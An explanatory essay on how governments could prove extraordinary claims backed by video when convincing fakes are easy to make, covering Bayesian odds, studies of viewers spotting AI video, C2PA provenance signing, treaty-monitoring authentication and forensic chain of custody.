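# Proving extraordinary official claims when video can be faked

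## What an official disclosure must prove and what video can add

An official disclosure is a public statement by a government or scientific body that something happened or exists, together with the supporting evidence. Most disclosures are routine, such as a health ministry reporting a measles outbreak or a geological survey reporting an earthquake, and hardly anyone asks for proof. Proof becomes difficult when a claim is extraordinary, meaning that an informed person would have thought it very improbable before seeing the evidence. Examples include reports of an unexplained craft in the sky or a catastrophe of a kind that nobody living has seen.

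Suppose a defence minister plays a two-minute video at a press conference, in which an object of no known type crosses a bay and stops suddenly above the water. Within the hour, viewers are replying that the video was made with software, and even an honest minister may have no answer ready. The viewers' doubt can be reasonable, because they have seen dozens of similar videos that were made with software and cannot tell on a phone screen whether this one is real.

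A full answer has to settle three separate questions. Authenticity is whether the recording came from the stated device, time and place, and whether anyone altered it without disclosing the change. Completeness is whether the ministry released everything a viewer needs to judge the recording, including what came before, after and around it. Interpretation is whether the recording's contents support what the minister says happened.

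A video can be authentic even when the claim it is offered to support is false. In an invented example, a mountain observatory publishes nine minutes of video of a brilliant disc that seems to hover over a ridge and then vanishes. The camera, date and location are as stated, and nobody has altered the file. But the disc is Venus, blurred by thin cloud, and it vanishes because it sets. If the observatory had released only the last twenty seconds, viewers would also have missed the slow drift towards the horizon that helps identify the planet.

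### The odds calculation

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of one to a hundred mean a probability of about one per cent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, joins the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

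The prior odds are the ones a person held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the ones that person should hold afterwards.

Take a viewer who puts the minister's object at one to a million. If such an object really did cross the bay, suppose there was an even chance, 0.5, that a military camera would catch it and the ministry would release a video like this. If there was no object, suppose the chance of such a video coming out anyway was 1 in 20,000, because forging one took a film studio and many people's silence. The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.00005, or 10,000, and the viewer's odds rise from one to a million to one to a hundred. That is an enormous shift for a single item, and it still leaves the claim probably false. (For some purposes it would be plenty. A one per cent chance of a tsunami is reason enough to leave the beach.)

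If convincing fakes become common and the chance of such a video appearing without a real object rises to one in four, the ratio drops to 2 and the posterior odds to one to 500,000. The chance of the video appearing with a real object stays at 0.5, because the object and the camera haven't changed. One in four is high for a ministry with a reputation to lose, but perhaps fair for an anonymous account. How much the speaker's identity should lower that figure is disputed.

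Proof of authenticity removes only forgery from the calculation. Suppose the one in four was all forgery, and honest mistakes such as planets, balloons and lens reflections added another 1 in 200. Ruling out forgery completely raises the ratio to 0.5 divided by 0.005, which is 100. That puts the viewer's odds at one to 10,000, and further work on the file won't change them because the remaining question is how to interpret the footage. Incomplete release also weakens the evidence. An agency with 100,000 hours of footage will have a few clips that look inexplicable even if nothing strange ever flew past its cameras. If it publishes only those, their existence is about as probable without a strange object as with one, and the ratio falls towards 1.

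Going further takes additional evidence of a different kind. Suppose a second country's radar and a university telescope also recorded the object, and each of the three items has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply to a million, which cancels the prior and gives even odds. Independent here means that once we know whether the object was there, learning that one item exists makes the others neither more nor less likely.

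Three copies of one agency's feed, such as the ministry's file, a television broadcast of it and a repost by an allied government, do not meet that condition. Given the first, the other two would turn up whether or not there was an object, so each contributes a ratio of 1. The total stays at 100 and the odds at one to 10,000, however many channels carry the picture. Many real cases fall in between. Two cameras on one ship share a clock and a crew, and two analysts from one office may share a mistaken assumption.

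Bayes' rule does not set the prior odds, so people who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two people agree that the whole body of evidence is 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If one began at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim, that person ends at 10 to 1 in favour. If the other began at 1,000,000 to 1 against, that person ends at 100 to 1 against.

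### Hume on testimony

David Hume made a version of this argument about miracles, without the arithmetic, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that testimony establishes a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. By this test, we should believe a witness who reports that a dead man has come back to life only if it would be a greater marvel for the witness to be lying or mistaken. In odds form, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds against the claim, so a claim with odds of a million to one against it needs a ratio of more than a million.

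Film once seemed to be an exception to this rule because it was much harder to fake than a story was to make up. Now that video is easy to generate, footage, like a story, is only an assertion.

The best-known early reply came in 1767 from Richard Price, the minister who had seen Bayes' essay into print. He pointed out that people rightly believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony, such as a newspaper's report of a lottery result. A modern example with round numbers is a lottery with a million tickets and a newspaper that prints the correct number 99 times in 100. The prior odds against any particular number are about a million to one. When the newspaper errs, it could print any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the chance of its printing this one by mistake is about one in a hundred million. The report is therefore about 99 million times as likely if the number was drawn as if it was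 not. This makes the posterior odds 99 to 1 that the report is correct, which matches the newspaper's usual reliability.

Price's reply depends on errors being scattered across many possible reports, but hoaxers and hopeful observers of the sky converge on the same few marvels. Hume had also noted that people enjoy wonder and pass it on. A false report of a disc is therefore far more probable than a false report of one particular lottery number. The reply works much better for a claim with details that a mistake or forger would be unlikely to produce, such as a predicted position in the sky where a rival observatory then finds the object. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing engines, calculated in 1837 that enough witnesses could outweigh any finite improbability, but only if they were independent, which the three copies of the feed were not.

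### How well viewers tell generated video from real

The fall from 10,000 to 2 assumed that viewers cannot tell real video from fake. Researchers have tested this assumption many times and found it mostly right.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 generated clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI, graphics or video production. The clips were silent and lasted about 8 to 12 seconds, and viewers could replay them as often as they liked. The generated clips came from 2025 generators. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent videos of everyday scenes. In January 2026 the AI company Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a trial of its own model with 1,043 participants.

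Two experiments come closer to official footage. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 student volunteers judged muted clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers viewed real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, mixed with clips that AI had generated from the first frame of that footage. The best scores come from *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people in a university laboratory watched clips of simple physical events, such as juice pouring into a glass, twice each.

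| Study | Viewers | Clips | Generated clips judged correctly | Real clips judged correctly | Ratio for "it looks real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 5 seconds, physical events | 78.4% overall | 78.4% overall | about 3.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | crisis footage | 60.3% | 71.9% | 2.1 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% | 1.6 |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 5 seconds, people speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 |
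| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 8–12 seconds, film, history, nature | 57% | 64% | 1.5 |
| Runway | 1,043 | 5 seconds, mixed | 56.1% | 58.0% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the share of real clips that viewers called real divided by the share of generated clips that they called real. Shi and colleagues give one overall figure, so their ratio is calculated as if errors fell evenly on both kinds of clip. A viewer's sincere impression that a clip is real multiplies the odds that a camera recorded it by between 1.3 and 3.6. This is weak evidence, and it bears only on whether the clip is authentic.

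Asking more viewers helps only to a limited extent, because people tend to misjudge the same clips. In the crisis study, 633 of about 16,000 generated clips fooled all five people who judged them. If errors had been independent and occurred at the average rate, only about 70 clips would have done so.

Runway's headline finding, that over 90 per cent of participants could not reliably tell real clips from generated ones, overstates how badly they did. To count as reliable, a participant had to get 15 of 20 clips right. Someone with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would fall short about three times in four. Runway also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model, though it generated each clip once and did not pick the best takes.

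A forger would pick the most convincing of several fakes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose still portraits this way because people who post such pictures do the same, and 165 users averaged 54 per cent. A forger would also choose the generator, and detection rates vary widely between generators. Reviewers of crisis footage recognised as fake 75.8 per cent of the clips from one open-source model, but only 40.7 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one. In the public-speaking study, viewers called clips from one setting of LTX 2.3, an open-source model, fake 25.2 per cent of the time, and real clips 24.0 per cent of the time. Viewers who saw five seconds without sound effectively could not tell that generator's clips from real ones, although detection software found them among the easier ones to identify.

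An earlier model from the same family had produced the most recognisable clips in the 2025 experiment, at 79 per cent. The subjects differ too much to measure progress precisely, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any cue that worked last year.

The 78.4 per cent in the laboratory still deserves weight. Participants knew that some clips were generated, and on the second viewing they looked away from the main action to search for faults. In one clip, the water level inside a dispenser never drops as it pours. Comparison also seems to help. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified the synthetic content when they had to choose between two intervals. Millions of people would examine an official video frame by frame, and they would probably expose a careless fake within hours. However, they would have no real version to compare it with, and failing to find faults is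 weak evidence when the best generators leave so few. The public-speaking study also has no figure for commercial generators on official statements, because Shykula and colleagues left those out to comply with platform rules.

### Doubt about genuine footage

A minister with a genuine video should worry more about real footage being mistaken for fake than about the reverse. Reviewers called real crisis footage AI-generated in 22.8 per cent of judgments. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognised real natural scenery as real only about 48 per cent of the time, which matters because strange sightings are usually set against landscape, water or sky. Watching AI videos may make this worse. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 participants, people who first watched clearly labelled AI videos then doubted the authenticity of human-made ones more than a control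 group did.

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone can gain an advantage by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. An official caught on camera can cast doubt on the video by saying it was made with AI, without showing that it is false. The audience is right to be more doubtful, because when fakes are common, any video is weaker evidence, even a genuine one. In experiments, the tactic's success has been more mixed than one would expect from the theory.

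People also tend to overestimate how well they can tell AI video from human-made video. Xue and colleagues found that participants ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high on average. The weakest quarter got 45 per cent of the clips right, which is worse than chance, yet placed themselves at about the 59th percentile. Participants who were more certain than accurate were more willing to share clips they took to be human-made with family or friends, but less willing to share clips they took to be AI. The data are correlational and the scenes were harmless, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that the same people would be first to pass on a verdict about the minister's video.

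### Longer footage and more cameras

The clips in these studies lasted five to twelve seconds where a length is reported, and no study showed viewers one event from several cameras. Shi and colleagues drew on real scenes filmed from three angles but used only one angle of each. The results therefore do not show that people would be fooled by twenty minutes of continuous footage from four positions. A longer recording leaves more room for errors like the one with the dispenser. Several views of one event must also be consistent in the object's position, speed and shadow.

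A video's length is becoming weaker evidence that it is real. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported in November that Google's latest video model makes clips of up to 15 seconds. According to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, Google had said that an earlier ten-second limit was not technical. The version released in August can continue an existing video from the point where it stops, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. A month later, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* introduced a system of cooperating AI agents for long narratives, designed to keep characters' appearance consistent. These developments make "too long to be fake" a poor argument for a disclosure to rely on, though they don't prove that a long fake would survive expert study.

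Agreement between camera angles is stronger evidence, but it could be faked even before generative AI. A conventional effects studio can build a scene once as a three-dimensional model and render it from any number of viewpoints, and the geometry will agree because every view shows the same model. Four consistent views from one ministry may therefore all come from one source, like the three copies of the feed. Four consistent views from a ministry, a fishing boat, an airline and a hostile neighbouring country are much harder to fake, because a forger would have had to influence all four sources.

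### Metadata, hashes and signatures

When the picture itself settles little, investigators can check the file's metadata, the details stored with a recording, such as the time, camera model and location. Metadata can help, but anyone can rewrite them with free software. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean someone tampered with the video, since many platforms strip metadata when a user uploads a file.

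A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole of a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whether the file is a snapshot or a feature film. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the ministry had printed the hash of its video in a newspaper on the day of the sighting, anyone who received the file a year later could recompute the number and confirm that this exact file had existed by that day, but they would learn nothing about how it was made. A compressed copy from social media would fail the check even if it looked identical.

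A digital signature also ties a file to its signer. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce a code, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data. This helps establish authenticity, because a stranger cannot pass off an altered version as the ministry's own. But the ministry can still sign a clip after cutting the minute that explains it, or sign genuine footage of Venus that it has mistaken for something extraordinary. The signature will also verify if the ministry's own staff generated the video.

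## The case for signing footage at its source

Supporters of signed footage argue that signing works better than trying to recognise fakes, though they accept that a dishonest ministry can sign a fabrication. A forger who can't fool viewers now may succeed later with a better video generator, but a better generator won't help forge a signature. On this view, governments and publishers should certify real footage from the moment the camera records it, instead of trying to catch every fake.

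The best-known standard for signing footage comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft co-founded. The open standard is used to attach a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, called its provenance, to photographs, video and sound. Several devices already support it, including the Leica M11-P and Canon EOS R1 cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone.

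Detection software does better than the viewers in the experiments above, but its weaknesses support the case for signing. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess in Microsoft's study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the company's own detectors would be about 95 per cent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which deliberate attacks pushed the accuracy of some detectors below 70 per cent, and occasionally below 30. People also trust better detectors more, so the fakes those detectors miss do more damage. Young and colleagues argue that when someone calls a real recording fake, the only protection worth trusting is a digital signature on the original file.

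A signature can be useful without being unbreakable, because extra security adds little once forgery is much rarer than honest error. In the earlier calculation, a one in four chance of forgery held the likelihood ratio to 2. If signing cuts that chance to 1 in 2,000 and honest mistakes stay at 1 in 200, the ratio rises to about 91, compared with 100 for perfect proof of authenticity.

### From the camera to the viewer

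Suppose the ministry's camera follows the C2PA standard. When the operator stops recording, the camera computes a hash of the video and assembles a set of statements about it, called assertions, such as the time, the place and the camera model. The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion (C2PA, 2025), and signers can add their own. Two kinds are compulsory. One lists what the signer says was done to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called a hard binding, contains the hash, which ties the assertions to this exact file.

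The camera next builds a claim, a small structure that connects the assertions to the signer, and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which is normally stored inside the video file.

To check the signature, a viewer's software needs the matching public key and some reason to think the key belongs to a real camera. A certificate provides both the owner's identity and a signature from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. A higher authority may vouch for that one in turn, and the software follows the chain up until it reaches an authority it already trusts. Web browsers check the identity of websites in the same way.

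C2PA keeps its own list of trusted authorities. Camera and software makers who join its conformance programme sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products meet its security requirements. Each certificate records the product's security level. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases every trust decision on the signer's identity. Trust in signed footage therefore depends heavily on who gets a listed certificate and how quickly C2PA removes a bad one.

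Certificates expire, and an old signature then stops verifying unless the software can tell that it predates the expiry. To prove that it does, the camera contacts a timestamp authority over the internet, which signs a statement that this exact file and manifest existed at that moment. A camera on a patrol boat may have no connection, so the standard lets the crew add the timestamp later, provided the certificate hasn't expired. But a timestamp added in port proves only that the video existed when the boat docked, and the time of the sighting still depends on the camera's own clock.

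When someone opens the video, the software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It verifies the signature, follows the certificate chain to the trusted list, and checks the timestamp. It should also check that the issuer has not revoked the certificate before its expiry date. If every check passes, the viewer sees a badge and can read the statements behind it.

Official videos are usually edited before release, so the standard also covers editing. If a press officer trims the recording in software that supports C2PA, the software writes a new manifest and lists the original as an "ingredient". Several rounds of editing produce a record like a family tree. The trimmed file doesn't contain the original, so viewers can't recompute the original's hash and must rely on the editing software, which, according to C2PA, checks each ingredient when the editor adds it and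 records the result. If the press officer crops the video in a program that ignores the standard, no record of the crop exists, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for it.

A manifest can show that the ministry cut something from the footage, but viewers can't see what it cut unless the ministry releases the original.

### Recovering a manifest that a platform has removed

Like other metadata, a manifest may not survive an upload to social media, where most people would see the minister's video. A screen recording discards the manifest too. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", usually an invisible watermark. Before release, software adds a pattern to the picture that is too faint to notice and encodes an identification number. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest online under that number. A checking tool that finds no manifest in the file can read the number from the pattern and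 fetch the stored copy. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it survives most ordinary compression and resizing.

The other kind of soft binding is a fingerprint, a number computed from the picture's general appearance. Unlike an ordinary hash, it usually stays the same after small changes, so a tool can search a database for a match even if nothing was added to the file. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, which is why Young and colleagues want a person to confirm each match in serious cases.

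A recovered manifest proves as much as it did before if the platform removed it but left the video data alone, because the original hash still matches. If the platform also recompressed the video, the hash no longer matches, and Young and colleagues treat the result as low-confidence because altering the picture would also cause a mismatch. The watermark is then most useful for leading people to the signed original, which they can compare with the copy. This helps an official disclosure as long as the ministry keeps the original online.

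Attackers can remove watermarks, and some recent demonstrations have done so with hardly any loss of quality. They can also copy a watermark from a genuine video onto a fake, though this is harder. A tool that checked only the watermark would then attach the genuine video's history to the fake, but one that also compared hashes would detect the mismatch.

### Simmons and the nuclear test treaties

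Decades before C2PA, engineers were working on signing data at the sensor for two governments that expected each other to cheat. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how the United States and the Soviet Union could police a nuclear test ban with seismometers placed on each other's territory. The monitoring state feared that the host would replace the record of an explosion with one that showed none. The host feared that the instrument would transmit other intelligence along with its seismic readings.

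Ordinary encryption could satisfy only the monitor. If the seismometer encrypted its readings, the host could not forge them, but it could not read them either. Giving the host the key would have let it read the readings but also forge them, since a single-key system uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) describes an arrangement in which the host received each key only after the exchange it protected and had to trust the contents until then.

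Two-key cryptography removed the wait. The seismometer encrypted its messages with a key that the host never learned, and the host held the matching decryption key from the start. The host could therefore read each message before sending it on and confirm that it contained only the agreed data, but could not forge one. Simmons called this authentication without secrecy.

In his numerical example, each reading is a binary number of 48 digits, and the instrument adds 16 zeros to the end before encrypting it. There are 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, but only 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to a number ending in 16 zeros. A host that sends a random forgery therefore has a 1 in 2¹⁶ chance, or 1 in 65,536, of having it accepted. Adding more zeros lowers this chance. Even if the forgery is accepted, the host will not have chosen the reading it contains.

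Omura's 1990 paper *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* described the same idea using digital signatures. A tamper-proof module inside the seismometer would sign each block of readings and send it to both governments, and perhaps to a United Nations site.

The monitoring state itself could still cheat. If it had built the instrument and knew the secret key, it could fake evidence of an explosion, and no third country could tell. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed joining two or more authentication channels. Each participant contributes one part of the system and has to trust only that part. All of them can read all the data, and an undetectable forgery would require every participant to collude. The paper deals only with data tampering, so seismologists would still have to work out whether an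 authentic reading came from a bomb or an earthquake.

This arrangement is stronger than C2PA's requirement of a single signature on each claim. If the ministry's camera also held a signing module from a rival government or a sceptical university, its footage would be much harder to dismiss as the ministry's invention. I know of no better model than Simmons's seismometer for authenticating an extraordinary disclosure.

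A military might still refuse to carry a rival's module, and Simmons had found one good reason. A signature can hide a message. In his simplest version, the instrument secretly has two encryption keys, and messages made with either one decrypt to the same reading. Choosing the first key sends a hidden 0 and choosing the second sends a hidden 1, while the host sees nothing wrong. In two signature schemes that were new at the time, about a third of each signed message was free for hidden use. (In the week after Simmons presented this work, the mathematician J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes, a reminder that signatures last only as long as the mathematics behind them.)

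Treaty monitors have adopted data authentication. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many states. According to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, the international network that monitors for nuclear tests now requires authentication before it certifies a station. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, a device that American developers worked on later. It is designed to let the host review the data and redact parts while the monitor remains confident that the data are authentic. An agency with footage from a classified sensor would want something similar.

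### Microsoft's study of the combined methods

Young and colleagues worked out what a checking tool might find if a file had a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. The manifest check has three possible results: present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five results each. That makes 75 combinations, of which they count 60 as possible given known attacks and errors. They sort these into five final states.

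| Result state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Media validates | The file is an exact copy of what the signer produced, and the manifest is in it |
| Match | The file is an exact copy, but the tool had to recover the manifest |
| Possible match | A person needs to compare the file with the stored version |
| Media modified | The file has changed, so the tool can't say who produced it |
| Indeterminate | The tool can't establish any provenance |

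Twenty of the 60 combinations give high confidence, either because the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches or because its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A watermark and a fingerprint without a matching hash are never enough. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the weaker signals to forensic investigators. Some combinations are far more common than others, so the count doesn't show how often files can be verified with high confidence. Young and colleagues expect that, for now, most files will have no provenance at all.

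The 60 combinations also assume that a company generated and signed the media online, in a secure data centre. That fits an AI company marking its own output much better than a camera on a patrol boat. Young and colleagues say high confidence isn't feasible for a conventional offline camera. The owners of many devices can change their programs, including the one that writes the manifest. Even if the owner can't copy the secret key, another program may be able to use it to sign something false.

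Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that holds the key and runs the signing program where the owner can't access them. The connection between the lens and the enclave also has to be protected, so that the enclave signs only pictures that came from the lens. Phones are much easier to secure than ordinary computers, because Android and iOS can report whether the signing program is running unmodified.

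Even good hardware may not be enough against advanced attackers such as states. Young and colleagues expect them to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even when all three are state of the art. They did not test this forecast, but it comes from a founding member of C2PA, which has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own standard. States are also among the most likely to forge or discredit an extraordinary disclosure.

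The attacks in the forecast differ greatly in seriousness. Stripping the manifest and watermark from a copy is fairly easy, and the ministry can respond by pointing to its signed original. Making a fake that passes as the ministry's own signed footage requires a stolen key, a compromised camera or a wrongly issued certificate. A state might manage any of these, but it would need far more resources and run some risk of exposure.

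An attacker can also mislead people with an accurate manifest. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, and the attacker then presents the record as proof that the scene is synthetic. A checker that displays only "AI-modified" helps the attacker, while one that shows the original and marks the altered area lets viewers see that the change was trivial.

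### The Nikon Z6III

In September 2025 the input problem appeared in a consumer camera, the Nikon Z6III, which had recently gained C2PA signing. A photographer found that its multiple-exposure feature could combine a new frame with an image already on the memory card, and that the camera would sign the result without checking where the earlier image had come from. The camera could therefore put a valid Nikon signature on a picture it had never taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates.

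The cryptography worked as designed, but the signing program wrongly treated the image as a picture the camera had taken. The camera then signed it with its own key, so nobody had to steal the key.

Revocation stopped further use of the certificates, but it could not separate genuine pictures from fakes. Both had the same kind of signature, which did not record whether a picture had come through the lens. Timestamps don't solve the problem either, because C2PA's rule is to check whether the certificate was valid when the camera signed, and a fake signed before the revocation passes. If checkers instead reject every picture from the affected period, honest photographers lose their proof. Checkers that never look up revocation may continue to show the fakes as valid.

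A ministry that had released real footage from such a camera that week would have had no working proof that the video was authentic. It would have needed other evidence of where the file came from, such as the original memory card and a record of who had handled it.

### Objections and replies

C2PA accepts the most common objection, that a signature doesn't show whether the scene is what it seems. Even a secure camera can film a screen playing a fake, and its manifest will accurately record the time and place of filming.

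Signers can mislead by leaving things out, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with AI, added an invisible watermark that marked them as synthetic, and signed them with manifests that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The manifests were cryptographically valid, although the watermarks contradicted them. The researchers didn't need to break the cryptography because the standard allows a signer to omit the field that discloses AI. When they checked manifest and watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed or cropped ones.

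The experiment slightly understates how hard the attack would be in practice. The researchers issued their own certificate, so a checker that consulted C2PA's trusted list should have reported an unknown signer. A government with a listed certificate would not trigger that warning. Checking for the watermark would still help, but only if the government had used a generator that adds a watermark and had not removed it.

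The most important objection for official disclosures is that a government can sign a falsehood. For a viewer who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the ministry would fabricate such a video if there were no object, the signed video's likelihood ratio falls from about 91 to about 5. The signature rules out forgery by outsiders, but this viewer mainly suspected the ministry.

Supporters can reply that a signature makes lying riskier. It is harder for a ministry to disown a clip that carries its own valid signature than a leaked one, and an investigator who later exposes the fake will have lasting evidence of who issued it. If the key is inside a sealed camera, the press office also has to tamper with the camera or stage something in front of it to get a fake signed, and more people are likely to know. I think these risks would deter some casual lies but would do little to deter a determined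 intelligence service. Simmons's second signature is a better answer to the objection because the viewer doesn't have to trust the ministry at all.

The American Civil Liberties Union has raised a different worry, that people will dismiss genuine footage because it has no signature. A bystander with an old phone may record something important and find that nobody believes it. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without its credentials. It says that signing is optional and that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has a manifest.

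That answer works while signatures are rare. If 2 per cent of genuine videos have one and no fakes do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by 0.98, barely changing them. If 95 per cent of genuine videos have one, a missing signature multiplies the odds by 0.05, and it becomes reasonable to doubt an unsigned video. The ACLU's concern therefore becomes more serious as more videos are signed. Young and colleagues also expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signing spreads, and say that recordings of atrocities, for example, would need other evidence.

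An unsigned video should be compared with other videos from people in the same position. If hardly any fishing boats carry signing cameras, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a fisherman's video is fake, even if every ministry signs its footage. Viewers are unlikely to allow for this without help, which is a problem for official disclosures too, because an independent recording from a fishing boat may be what would corroborate a ministry's signed video.

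### What governments do now

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden set out to let Americans check that communications from their government were authentic. He directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on provenance and labelling, after which the White House budget office would tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they published. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a survey of the available techniques in 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the budget office had issued its instruction, which removed the legal basis for the government-wide plan.

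A smaller effort had begun in the Pentagon. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress told the Defense Media Activity, which distributes the military's photographs and video, to run a pilot of open provenance standards on official imagery. A pilot covers far less than a rule that agencies sign everything they release. If an agency signs only occasionally, the public has no reason to expect a signature and learns little when one is missing in a crisis.

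National cybersecurity agencies have also issued joint guidance on C2PA. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, the agencies think the standard makes it easier to establish who published something, but depends on wide adoption and can't stop a legitimate signer from making misleading statements.

Legislators have focused more on AI-generated media than on official footage. The table gives the main laws that Young and colleagues listed in January 2026, with their start dates as of that month.

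| Law | Start | Main provenance duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | already in effect | Companies must reduce systemic risks, including deceptive content; the Commission's election guidance names provenance as one way |
| China's deep synthesis rules | already in effect | Providers must mark AI-generated content, and nobody may remove the marks |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Providers must tell users when realistic output comes from AI |
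| EU AI Act | August 2026 | Providers must mark generated media in a form that machines can read |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | AI providers must embed hidden disclosures and offer a public detection tool |

The European date was already in question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty.

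California's law also covers platforms and cameras. From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show users the information it contains about a file's origin and, where technically feasible, keep it. That should reduce the stripping that makes watermark recovery necessary. But Young and colleagues warn that the wording may also cover older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit, so platforms could end up showing false dates and places next to properly signed ones. They also say that current technology can't make disclosures "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is another of the law's aims.

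From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must let owners record provenance. A government buyer could then get a signing camera without a special order, though the owner would still choose whether to switch the feature on. Young and colleagues also mention recent bills that would require state agencies to add provenance to everything they publish. Of the measures they describe, those bills come closest to covering the minister's video.

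## The case for forensic examination and documented custody

Most existing footage has no digital signature, whether it is in government archives, on old security recorders or on bystanders' phones. Forensic examiners and many lawyers therefore start with questions that apply to any recording: where did it come from, and who has handled it since? The answers make up its chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it.

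Courts dealt with faked pictures of extraordinary things long before AI. In 1869 a New York court heard the case of William Mumler, who sold portraits showing a ghost beside the sitter. Professional photographers testified about how to make such a picture with ordinary tricks. The magistrate released him anyway, because showing that someone could fake a ghost did not prove that Mumler had. Riana Pfefferkorn (2020), in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, describes today's forensic video analysts as the successors of those photographers.

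Good custody affects the odds calculation in much the same way as a signature, but it relies on documents and witnesses rather than a key. It lowers the chance that a video like the minister's would appear if there were no real object, because it limits who could have altered the file.

### Handling the original recording

Suppose the minister's patrol boat had an ordinary camera and recorder. The crew should begin by exporting the video with the recorder's own software. Many recorders store video in the manufacturer's own format, together with data about the camera and the time of each frame, and a direct export can keep that data. Playing the video on a monitor and recording the screen instead creates a new video with its own frame rate, resolution and metadata. The crew should also compare the recorder's clock with a reliable one and write down the difference.

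The crew should compute a hash as soon as the export finishes, before the file goes onto any network. Pfefferkorn describes a 2018 test of five models of police body camera. In four of them, an attacker could download footage, edit it and put it back without a trace. A hash computed after such an attack would match the altered file. The crew should also send the hash to a court or a university the same day, so the ministry can't later swap the file undetected.

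From then on, examiners work only on copies. They may brighten a copy, enlarge part of it or slow it down, and they note each tool and setting so that someone else can start from the original and get the same result. Each transfer and edit goes into a log with the name, time, reason and hash. If the hash on arrival matches the hash on departure, nobody changed the file on the way. A gap in the log shows when someone could have changed the file.

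The ministry should keep the original file, the recorder and the camera for outside examiners, because some tests need them. The pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to light, which leaves a faint pattern in its pictures. An examiner can measure the pattern in test footage from the camera and look for it in the disputed video. The examiner can also compare the file's structure with other files from the same recorder. These tests connect a video to a device, so they don't depend on finding mistakes made by an AI generator. But heavy compression can erase the pattern, and a forger with access to the camera may be able to copy it.

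Custody records are weaker evidence in an official disclosure because the ministry keeps its own log. A dishonest ministry could invent the entries, just as it could sign a fabricated video. A hash sent out on the first day can't expose a fake made before then.

### The Berkeley Protocol

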